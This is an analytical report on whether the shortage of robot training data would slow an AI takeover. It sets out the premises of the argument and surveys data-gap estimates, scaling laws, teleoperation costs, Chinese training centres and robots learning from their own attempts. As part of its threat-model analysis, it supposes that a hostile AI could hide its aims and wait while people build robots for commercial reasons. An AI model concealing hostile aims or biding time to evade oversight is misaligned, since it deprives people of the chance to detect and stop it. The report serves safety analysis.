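# Scarcity of physical-world data as a limit on AI takeover

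## The argument that physical data would slow an AI takeover

Physical-world data, the recordings from which robots could learn manual work, is scarce. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but no comparable stock of recorded physical action exists. Robots learn largely from robot interaction data, which records what a robot senses, what it does and what happens next. People usually have to make these recordings specifically for training.

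In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. To do so, they might need machines that can build, repair and fight. If a shortage of physical-world data made those machines slow to learn, people would have more time to see the danger and act on it.

### Software and physical work in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have improved very fast at computer work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, which is within six percentage points of human performance. Leading models already match or exceed people at competition mathematics problems, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But the same article puts robots' success rate on household tasks such as folding clothes and washing dishes at 12%.

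Robots do useful work in orderly surroundings. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found them delivering food in several cities and carrying goods through warehouses. Most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remained in the laboratory, and robots typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people. Rivière and Denain see the main obstacle as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining, which few demonstrations show at all. They consider speed less important because a slow robot can work twenty hours a day.

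Investment in humanoid robots and shipments of them are growing faster than the robots' skills. Venture capital investment in humanoid robot companies reached nearly $12 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than double the record set in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms, according to Sellers (2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). In April, a staff member at a robot-training centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou told Reuters reporters that the humanoids managed simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output, and might catch up in two to three years (*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, reprinted by SigmaLive).

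Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, blames a lack of data. Dexory sells the data its robots collect, so she has a commercial interest in that explanation, but researchers and executives gave Reuters a similar one. A robot may perform a task at one workstation and fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

Experts have also been too pessimistic about robots before. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard manual challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision, after training on more demonstrations. But their reliability across the challenges averaged only about 52%, according to Rivière and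 Denain, and nobody showed the key-turning robot working on other locks.

### The premises and the tests

A takeover would not necessarily require superhuman intelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people, command more resources, and so prevail if they coordinated. A program can be copied within a data centre, but many resources lie outside it, and obtaining them takes physical work.

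Unsupervised physical capability is the ability of AI systems to do physical work without people doing it, directing it or being able to stop it. A factory worker who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece does not count, because a person does the work. A robot that someone steers remotely does not count either. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items, comes closer because it works without anyone steering it and calls for a person only in rare cases. But Amazon's staff can still switch it off. That safeguard could weaken as robots spread. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded a robot safety laboratory, point out that shutting down a large fleet may require physical intervention in many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

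With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A takeover requires unsupervised physical capability.
2. Unsupervised physical capability requires a large amount of robot interaction data.
3. Robot interaction data accumulates only at the speed of the real world.
4. Nothing else can replace it.
5. People would therefore have time to notice a takeover in the making and respond.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the closest published argument to this one. It disputes forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems do the work of AI research. Many of these forecasts assume that a superintelligent AI would quickly "solve robotics". The essay argues that robots lack large, varied training data and that their failed attempts cost far more than a language model's. Researchers can check an improvement to a language model on a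 computer, but they need physical trials to check an improvement to a robot. However, the essay is about the automation of labour, so it doesn't support the premise that a takeover requires robots.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems would need extensive physical capabilities to take over. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow, holds that "many routes to AI takeover" run through AI control of new physical infrastructure, but not that all of them do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes that takeover would be "trivial" for AI systems once every country relied on an entirely automated military. Her claim implies that physical supremacy would be enough for a takeover, but leaves open whether AI systems could succeed with much less. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster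 Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a path on which superintelligent AI runs an economy of robots before it takes over. Earlier on that path, AI might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

The argument rests on how long physical data takes to collect. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has put the shortage at a "100,000-year data gap", observes that a person who spends eight hours generating robot data produces eight hours of data, as Lichtenberg reports. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts this with synthetic environments such as video games, where an AI system can run through potentially billions of attempts. But Goldberg's ratio applies to each worker. A thousand people recording at once produce a thousand hours of data in an hour, so the total depends on how many people and robots someone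 is willing to pay for.

The most disputed point is whether anything could replace physical data. A reader commenting on the Inference Magazine essay argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should do at least as well. Alt and colleagues doubt that superintelligent language models would simply solve robotics, because models trained on text and images still lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, and robot control still requires adaptation to each task and each body. Neither argument settles the matter, since Alt and colleagues draw their evidence from present models and the reader is describing far stronger ones.

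Four tests follow from the premises:

- Does a takeover need unsupervised physical capability?
- Is robot interaction data slow to gather?
- Can AI systems avoid the need for it?
- Would the delay last long enough to matter?

Even a severe shortage of physical-world data would offer no protection if a takeover could succeed without robots, or if AI systems could get round the shortage by practising in simulation, learning from far fewer examples or hiring people. A substitute that supplied half of what a robot must learn would shorten the delay without ending it. Whether the remaining delay was long enough would depend on how quickly people could detect a threat, agree about it and act.

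### Steps in parallel and in sequence

Robots lack several things besides data, and the total delay depends on whether these can be developed in parallel. Suppose, for illustration, that robots need three things before they can do physical work unsupervised: data that takes four years to gather, factories that take three years to build, and better hands that take two years to develop. The work would take four years, the length of the slowest step, if all three steps ran in parallel, but nine years if each had to wait for the one before.

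If the data shortage vanished, the parallel project would take three years, because the factories would become the slowest step, and the sequential project would take five. The shortage therefore adds one year to the parallel project and four to the sequential one. In general, if gathering data takes *d* years and the slowest other step takes *m* years, the shortage adds *d* − *m* years to a parallel project, or nothing if *d* is smaller than *m*.

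Real projects do some steps in sequence and others in parallel. Data recorded with one robot hand may not work well for another, so developers may have to build a new hand before they can collect the best data for it. With the figures above, two years of work on hands followed by four years of data collection would take six years, with the factories being built during the same period.

The date when data collection starts matters as much as the order of events. If collection takes four years and companies begin three years before any AI system could attempt a takeover, the remaining delay is only one year. Companies have already begun, and Jinga describes makers of humanoid robots building "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves to record their movements. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without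 human labour, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. She bases her forecast partly on the expectation that physical work and software will be automated in parallel.

### Why physical automation should come later

Forethought gives three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones. Cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in important fields such as AI research. Far more data exists on how people complete them, in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Cognitive tasks are also entirely virtual, so they avoid many real-world frictions.

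Only one of those reasons concerns data. Even abundant robot recordings would not reduce the variety of physical work or its practical frictions. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives an example of such frictions in his debate with Cotra. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's pavement delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well, and had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots did not spread everywhere. Lee suspects that a combination of repairs, upkeep and thin profit margins held the robots back, and does not think that any major technical breakthrough was missing.

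Forethought also expects physical automation to move more slowly once it starts. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfected design. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note. It tentatively estimates that a stock of self-replicating robots would take about a year to double for the first time, but this estimate depends on more assumptions than its prediction about which kind of automation comes first.

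### A delay or a barrier

The premises above support at most a delay in AI systems gaining unsupervised physical capability, not a permanent barrier, because data would keep accumulating, even if slowly. Lee comes closest to describing a barrier. He gives a 10 or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives, and his median forecast is 50 years. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years.

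The delay due to data alone could be much shorter than either forecast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is correct, since 1,000 people working for four months make about 333 years. But the conclusion also depends on AI by then learning from experience as efficiently as a person does, and on employers agreeing to the recording. A robot would also have to turn footage of people working into movements of its own body.

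Even a delay of a few years could matter for safety. As long as AI systems depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts, those people can refuse to work or disconnect the machines. Researchers would also have longer to find and correct dangerous aims in AI systems that were already capable but still confined to computers. Alt and colleagues see the gradual spread of robots as a period when humanity can choose what kind of physical AI it wants. Factories and fleets of robots are also harder to hide than a change in software.

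Forethought expects "huge" incentives to automate physical production, from cheap goods to military advantage, and companies and governments are already paying for robots and the data to train them. An AI system with hostile aims might therefore not need to gather the data itself. It could wait while people did so for commercial reasons, and until it acted, the growing number of robots would look like economic progress.

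## How large the shortage of robot data is

The length of any delay depends on how much data robots need and how much already exists. Published estimates of the shortfall range from almost nothing to a factor of 100 million, mostly because people measure it against different targets.

### What a robot learns from

Robots that learn to handle objects usually learn from human demonstrations. A person might steer a robot through pouring water into a glass while the robot records its camera images and the position of each joint. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how developers turn such a recording into training examples. They give the images and joint positions from one moment to the policy, the model that turns sensor readings into movements. The policy predicts the next movement, typically as a set of joint angles. If it predicts an elbow angle of 42 degrees and the person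 moved the robot's elbow to 45, the training program adjusts the policy to make the error slightly smaller. This method, called imitation learning, takes a very large number of such corrections.

Small errors matter more for a robot than for a chatbot. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), an account of a Chinese industry panel, Guo Junliang of the robotics company Spirit AI says that a language model can score well with an answer that merely looks reasonable, but an error of a few millimetres can send a robot's whole movement off course. One slip may put the arm in a position that no recording covers, which is likely to make the next prediction worse.

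Text needs far less preparation than robot recordings. Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in any existing passage, so one passage yields many examples. Potter cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text existed in 2024. Robot recordings also need details that text does not. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the same command can produce different motions on different robots, so each recording should describe the robot's body, calibration and timing.

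### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. At the time, the largest dataset from teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely, held about one year of recordings. He concludes that, at that rate of collection, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

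Goldberg does not show the conversion from tokens to years, and credits it to a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. It can be roughly reconstructed using the assumptions in *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) of 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. That is 23,400 tokens an hour, or about 205 million in a year of reading day and night. In 100,000 years, a person would read about 20 trillion tokens, which is consistent with Potter's statement that the biggest models train on tens of trillions.

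The result is accurate only to an order of magnitude. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg described the 100,000 years as the time needed to read the text alone, without the images. The total also depends on how long the reader reads each day. Reading around the clock for 100,000 years takes about 876 million hours, while reading eight hours a day takes 292 million.

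Goldberg's projection of the arrival date is much weaker than his measure of the gap, because it assumes that data collection never speeds up. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) cites an estimate by the company BrainCo that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality data, or about 57 years, in early 2026. Although this is a worldwide total and Goldberg's one year was a single dataset, individual holdings have also grown. Yicai's *机器人为什么还不够聪明？* (2026) reports that the leading companies have up to about 300,000 hours of real-robot data, or 34 years.

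Goldberg's 876 million hours are about 1,750 times BrainCo's total. If that total doubled every year, it would reach his figure in about eleven years. Outside researchers have much less data. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*.

### Smaller targets

Chinese industry estimates set a much lower target. Jia (2026), in *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙*, reports that robots need on the order of ten million hours of real-world data for their "ChatGPT moment". BrainCo gave the same target, which is only 20 times its 500,000 hours. That leaves a gap of 95%, although Gasgoo describes it as "exceeding 99%".

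None of these reports explains where the ten million figure comes from. Peng Pai, a co-founder of the street-cleaning robot company COWAROBOT, told the Huxiu panel that such targets come from past experience or from converting language-model token counts, and that nobody can yet verify or refute them. Another panellist, Zheng Yujing, guessed that robots that handle objects might need at least 100,000 to a million hours of data. BrainCo's total already falls within that range.

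Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, expects that robots will need perhaps 100 million hours of data to gain general ability. In an interview with Shen, *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻*, he predicted a marked advance by early 2028 if the industry reached ten million hours. Yao runs a company that supplies robot data, so he has an interest in large targets. He thinks tens of thousands of people, or somewhat more than 100,000, could record ten million hours within a year using portable devices instead of robots. That would be 100 hours each for 100,000 people.

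The roboticist Chris Paxton counts tokens instead. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, he asks how long robots would take to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. He allows one useful token per camera frame and ten frames a second. One robot running without a break would need about 6,340 years (Paxton's own figure of 6,377 is slightly off). Because no robot gathers useful data every second of the day, he multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. He then reduces the wait in three steps:

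- With 1,000 robots working at once, it falls to 70 years.
- With ten years of simulated data for each year of robot data, it falls to 7 years.
- With ten years of human video for each year of robot data, it falls to 0.7 years.

An experiment suggested that simulation could cut the robot data needed 100-fold, but Paxton doubts that this reduction would last and uses a factor of ten. He also divides by ten for video, because he assumes that simulation and video teach different things and that their benefits multiply. He acknowledges that this may be false, and his final figure is still optimistic. If the benefits add instead, one year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video make 21 years of data, and dividing 70 by 21 gives about 3.3 years. He puts the cost of running the fleet for a year at around a billion dollars.

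In *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an overview by the investment firm Wing, another roboticist, Sergey Levine, instead compares robot data with the datasets used to train models on several kinds of media, and finds a gap of only one to two orders of magnitude. Wing takes this to mean about a million hours of robot data, starting from the roughly 10,000 hours on which Physical Intelligence trained its first general model.

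The table compares each target with the 500,000 hours that BrainCo counted.

| Target | Hours | Multiple of 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng's guess, in Huxiu | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.2 to 2 |
| Levine's comparison, as converted by Wing | about 1 million | 2 |
| Chinese industry target, in Jia | 10 million | 20 |
| Paxton's 2 trillion tokens, before any savings | 56 million | about 110 |
| Yao's estimate, in Shen | 100 million | 200 |
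| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 876 million | about 1,750 |
| 100 trillion tokens of text read aloud, in Gasgoo | 10 billion | 20,000 |

The largest published estimate of the gap comes from Wang Tao, a co-founder of RoboScience, who told Yicai that robots have between a million and 100 million times less data than language models. Applied to a stock of 300,000 hours, even the lower multiple gives 300 billion hours, 30 times the bottom row of the table, so he is probably comparing something other than hours. RoboScience also produces training data from video and simulation, so it stands to gain from a huge shortage of real recordings.

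The size of the existing stock is uncertain too. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the chipmaker has a million hours of recordings of people at work, with their head and hand movements tracked. If each of these counted as a full hour of robot data, the ten-million-hour target would be less than seven times the stock. But the recordings contain no robot movements or force measurements, so their value depends on how well human motion transfers to a robot's body.

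### What an hour of data is worth

All these ratios treat an hour of one kind of data as equal to an hour of another. Reading time measures how long a person takes to read a text, not how much a model can learn from it. Wing notes that thirty frames of a gripper slowly approaching a cup carry much less information than thirty tokens of text. Goldberg also expects robots to need more data than language models, because he considers their task more complex. However, each camera image becomes at least hundreds of tokens, and Paxton counts only one token per image as useful. If a hundred were useful, his estimate of 56 million hours would fall to 560,000, roughly what BrainCo says already exists.

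Robots can also start with general knowledge learned from images. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), this knowledge made demonstrations far more useful to a robot pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, but did not replace them. With the same demonstrations, the robot scored 0.90 out of 1 when its vision network had first learned from a large collection of images, and 0.03 when the network started untrained. It scored zero when the researchers kept the image-trained network fixed instead of letting it adapt to the task.

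Earlier training on other robot tasks also reduces the data needed for a new one. *Physical AI* describes a Toyota Research Institute study in which a broadly trained model needed three to five times less data for a new task than a model trained on that task alone. Without training on the new task, the broadly trained model had mixed results.

Many hours of robot recordings add little to training. *Physical AI* compares them to repeated text because successive movements closely resemble each other, and the benefit of training a language model on the same text falls quickly after about four passes. In one simulated test, researchers matched the best existing results using only the most helpful demonstrations, less than a third of the total. Peng told the Huxiu panel that a street-cleaning robot may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road, while one plastic bag at a busy market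 can expose a fault in how it perceives soft obstacles.

Repetition makes the existing data less useful than its total hours suggest. Lian He of the data company Lightwheel AI told the same panel that only a third to a half of a skilled collector's working day yields usable video. But this waste also suggests that a well-chosen collection could be much smaller than the targets above. A product manager at a robot-training centre in Beijing told Jia that 10,000 good hours might matter more than a million repetitive ones.

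Differences between robot bodies could raise the data requirement again. A reader of Paxton's post asked whether each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens, since two robots may have to grasp the same object differently. At least some walking skill transfers between bodies. *Physical AI* reports an experiment with about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, in which training on more bodies improved performance on unfamiliar bodies more than adding data for the existing ones did. The best policy then worked on two real robots without further training. Grasping depends more on the details of contact, so the result may not extend to robot hands.

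### What ten times more data buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error or success changes with the amount of data, model size or computation. Two forms are common in robotics. Under a power law, the error after *N* hours of data is *E* = *aN*⁻ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are positive constants, so each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same number. Under a log-linear law, the success rate is *S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*, with its own constants, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points.

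In an invented example, a robot succeeds 60% of the time after 1,000 hours of training data. Ten times as much data would halve its failures under the power law (with *b* at about 0.3), raising its success rate to 80%, but would add only five percentage points under the log-linear law, raising it to 65%.

| Hours of data | Success under the power law | Success under the log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
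| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 million | 95% | 75% |
| 10 million | 97.5% | 80% |

To succeed 99% of the time, the robot would need about 210 million hours of data under the power law and 63 billion under the log-linear law. A target in hours therefore means little unless it specifies the required reliability. Real curves also level off. The usual formula for language models includes a fixed error that more data can't remove, and a log-linear law must fail before success reaches 100%.

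*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers, and over 15,000 tests on real robots. A robot's shortfall from a perfect score shrank as the number of places and objects in its training data grew, roughly following a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Four people then recorded enough data in one afternoon to train robots on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places.

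Higher reliability seems to require much more data. The same researchers predicted that scoring 0.99 at positioning a computer mouse would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times the 32 that had given a score above 0.9. At the 50 demonstrations they recommend for each combination, that is almost 60,000 for one simple task. They did not test this prediction.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found a log-linear scaling law for training robots on first-person video of people. On RoboTwin, a simulated test of two-armed robots, the success rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000, or 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, ten million hours would raise it to about 93%. But the robots already succeeded 69.5% of the time with no such video, so most of their skill came from other training.

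More data cannot overcome every limit. *Physical AI* describes a simulation study of precise tasks in which the number of demonstrations needed grew without bound as the required precision approached the limit of the whole system. Adding a wrist camera or using a more skilled demonstrator moved that limit. *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that existing curves mainly describe how robots improve before deployment, not how a working robot might build on its own experience.

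### Engineering in place of data

Some roboticists think conventional engineering can do much of what others expect from data. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, summarises a debate on this question at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. An engineer can program a robot to calculate which joint angles will bring its hand to a cup, or to plan a path around an obstacle, and the robot then needs no demonstrations of that part of the task.

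In The Robot Report's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (2025), Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned that without mathematical models of the task, developers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland argued that real-world data is too scarce and manual tasks too varied for the approach that worked with language. Frank Park of Seoul National University added that known principles of force and motion can guide which data to collect.

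Daniela Rus of MIT replied that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the demonstrations covered more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining the two approaches, and Tedrake agreed that robots would probably need both.

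Goldberg, who moderated the debate, accepts that learning from data will eventually win. Paxton, who once favoured planning methods, reached the same conclusion in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. Goldberg still argues for engineering because it is a faster way to make robots reliable enough to sell, and those robots can then collect data while they work. He cites Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his editorial, but it comes mostly from one kind of work.

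Engineering therefore weakens the premise that nothing can replace physical data, at least for tasks that people can describe precisely. Much of this engineering is software work, which AI systems are already good at, so they could speed it up without waiting for more recordings. They would still need real robots to find out where their calculations fail, such as when a cup is wet or a cardboard box gives way.

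## Teleoperation and data from robots at work

Teleoperation is one of the main sources of robot interaction data because the robot needs no skill of its own. Once robots can do useful work, they can record their own attempts, so each hour of data takes much less human labour. How fast the shortage shrinks depends largely on how soon robots reach that point.

### From the controls to the recording

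Fernando Flores, an operator at the San Francisco company Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). He uses mechanical controllers to make the arms pick up a pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again. He also moves the mug and changes the objects around the coffee maker to vary the recordings.

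Humanoid robots are harder to steer because the operator must control the legs as well as the arms. Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a portable system, TWIST2, that uses virtual-reality equipment to track the operator's whole body. Earlier systems either controlled parts of the body separately or depended on expensive motion-capture equipment.

BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) describes the recordings in HIW-500, a dataset of housework by the Unitree G1 humanoid. Each recording combines video from the robot's head and wrists, at 30 frames a second, with the state of its 29 joints, its commands and a written label for each step. These streams have to be aligned in time, though cameras and joint sensors run at different rates and with different delays. In Gao's *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (2026), an engineer says that an error of milliseconds greatly reduces a recording's value.

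Jia reports that at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, staff break each task into steps and write a standard procedure before anyone records it. Software then does most of the labelling and checking of the recordings, and people do the rest. If they find a fault, the operator has to record the task again.

Much of the recorded data is never used to train a policy. Flores deletes attempts in which he spills coffee, and Encord rejects a recording with more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds. A project manager in Beijing told Jia that hesitant movements also count as low quality. This filtering gives the policy clean examples to copy, but it also removes mistakes that could have helped it learn to recover. Some training centres have begun keeping failed attempts and the corrections that followed.

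### A good fit for the body, a poor record of touch

Potter says the main advantage of teleoperation is that the data closely matches what the robot can do, because the robot performed every movement. But Gao reports that a company that changes its robot may have to collect almost all of its data again.

Operators are surprisingly clumsy at steering robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which six operators steered robots through five tasks, each attempting every task 20 times. One task was to put a phone, a case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and close it. Almost anyone could do this by hand, but the operators succeeded only 75% of the time.

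Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, so they have to judge by sight whether a plug has caught on the edge of a socket or a grip is starting to slip. This is one reason Potter doubts that teleoperation produces really good data on delicate handling.

The recordings usually lack touch data as well. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots in *RoboMIND 2.0*, but only 12,000 of them include touch data. They found that adding touch data improved fine manipulation.

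Hardware costs and safety also restrict where people can record data. Shi, Peng and colleagues describe robot teleoperation as confined to laboratories for these reasons, but HIW-500's operators worked in real homes in Southeast Asia.

### China's training centres

China collects robot training data on an industrial scale. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, counted more than 70 robot training centres in operation by the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. According to CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), the operating centres should produce about ten million hours of data in 2026, which would nominally meet the Chinese industry's target in one year.

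CAICT itself doubts that the usable amount will be anywhere near as large. It notes that raw recordings must be cleaned, aligned, labelled and converted before a developer can train on them. Centres disagree about how to divide a task into steps and what counts as success, so developers cannot easily combine data from different centres. Some centres sell recordings without training a robot on them to see whether they help.

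Duplication is the other problem. Centres that imitate homes concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying desks, which are easy to record and look good in demonstrations. CAICT's example of a neglected task is pulling a tangled load of wet washing out of a machine and hanging it up. Even within a popular task, the recordings may cover only a few kinds of table and combinations of objects.

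The Beijing centre says it can produce 180,000 hours of data a year, but it has delivered nearly 30,000 to outside customers. Some of the difference is data the centre uses to train its own robots. But the stated capacity looks high. The centre has just over 150 robots (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). If they produced all the data, each would have to supply about 1,200 hours a year, or four hours a day for 300 days, which is twice the two useful hours a day that CAICT assumes.

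The quality of the data is just as hard for outsiders to judge. The centre's director told Zhang that more than 95% of its data meets the required standard. But Alibaba's Qwen team examined recordings from one make of robot arm in RoboMIND, the centre's public dataset, and 81% failed a test of whether the commands matched how the arm then moved. A policy trained on such recordings can learn the wrong connection between command and result, even if the movements are tidy enough to pass inspection.

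RoboMIND is nevertheless among the most varied public collections. The 2025 version covers 759 tasks, 1,139 objects and six kinds of robot in just over 1,000 hours of recordings, which average about 12 seconds each. *RoboMIND* (2024), the paper on the first version, names simple backgrounds as a limitation. HIW-500 has half as many hours but much longer recordings. *In-The-Wild Humanoid Dataset*, a catalogue entry from the data seller Claru, lists more than 23,000 recordings in HIW-500, an average of about 78 seconds each.

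Both datasets are larger than DROID, an earlier academic dataset of about 350 hours that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to record. Together they still amount to less than 0.02% of ten million hours.

### What the missing hours would cost

If an operator produces 1,000 usable hours of data a year, collecting ten million hours in one year would take 10,000 operators. Collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, in the same time would take 876,000. If each usable hour requires two paid hours at $20 each, wages would come to $400 million for the smaller target and about $35 billion for the larger one.

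Published figures suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. A full-time data collector in a large Chinese city told Gao that the job pays about 250 yuan a day and requires at least three usable hours of data. That is about $12 per usable hour, at seven yuan to the dollar, and 750 usable hours in a year of 250 working days. However, most of the collectors Gao describes wear cameras, and steering a robot is probably slower. For teleoperation, CAICT cites a cost of 275 yuan, or about $39, per usable hour at large centres, including wages, the site and wear on the robot. Small operations can pay several thousand yuan per hour.

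| Basis | Cost per usable hour | 10 million hours | 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese wages alone, from Gao | $12 | $120 million | $10 billion |
| Full cost at a large Chinese centre, from CAICT | $39 | $390 million | $34 billion |
| The example above, wages alone | $40 | $400 million | $35 billion |
| Encord's highest price, from the Miami Herald | $1,000 | $10 billion | $876 billion |

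At Chinese rates, ten million hours would cost about 3% of the nearly $12 billion that venture capitalists put into humanoid robot companies in the first eleven months of 2026. The larger target would cost almost three times the full $12 billion, but the biggest technology companies could still afford it. In February 2026, Amazon alone expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, many of them in AI.

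The number of robots limits data collection more than wages do. At CAICT's rate of two useful hours a day for 300 days, one robot yields 600 hours of data a year, so collecting ten million hours in a year would take about 16,700 robots, and 876 million hours would take nearly 1.5 million. CAICT calculates a similar number for the smaller target, 21,200 robots working for a year, from the 1.1 trillion tokens that a model with 55 billion parameters would need if robot models followed the same scaling law as language models. Jia reports that China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so the smaller fleet is within reach. A second shift of operators would roughly halve the number of robots needed.

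So neither money nor time rules out collecting ten million hours of teleoperation data. Getting enough variety is harder. A company could reach that total by paying 10,000 people to fold towels by teleoperation for a year, but a robot trained on that data would only learn to fold towels.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Working robots could supply data without an operator for each machine. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a talk at New York University, Goldberg (2025) calls this a "data flywheel". Each robot records its work, including its failures and the times a person takes over to correct it. The robots' maker retrains the policy on these recordings and sends the new version to every robot. The update makes the robots more useful and easier to sell.

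Simple imitation makes poor use of this data, because most of it shows a robot doing the task imperfectly. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, can use failures too. The robot typically receives a score of one if it completes the task and zero if it fails. It is hard to tell from a single score which of several thousand movements caused a failure, so a second model learns to estimate the chance of success at each moment. Training then favours the movements that raise this estimate.

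Physical Intelligence applied this approach to real robots in 2025 with a policy called π\*0.6, which learned in rounds from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. In 2026 the company trained its next general model, π0.7, partly on recordings of its reinforcement-trained robots at work.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortened the cycle by updating the policy while the robots worked. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy and practised eight tasks, from restocking a freezer to brewing tea. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the policy's average score was 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for the same kind of policy trained only on demonstrations. The largest gains came on tasks lasting three to five minutes, where the score rose from 0.68 to 0.91.

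Those figures make the robots look slightly better than they were. On the long tasks, human judges gave half marks for steps that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that the robots finished 91% of the time. The policy had also trained beforehand on earlier robots' successes and failures, which alone raised the overall average to 0.88. During the four hours, people stepped in to correct it.

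*Learning from Fleet Experience* removed human corrections from the last stage of training. Across five tasks, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Human corrections raised this to 81.0%, and learning from the robots' own attempts raised it to 97.3%. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy more often on what the successful robots had done.

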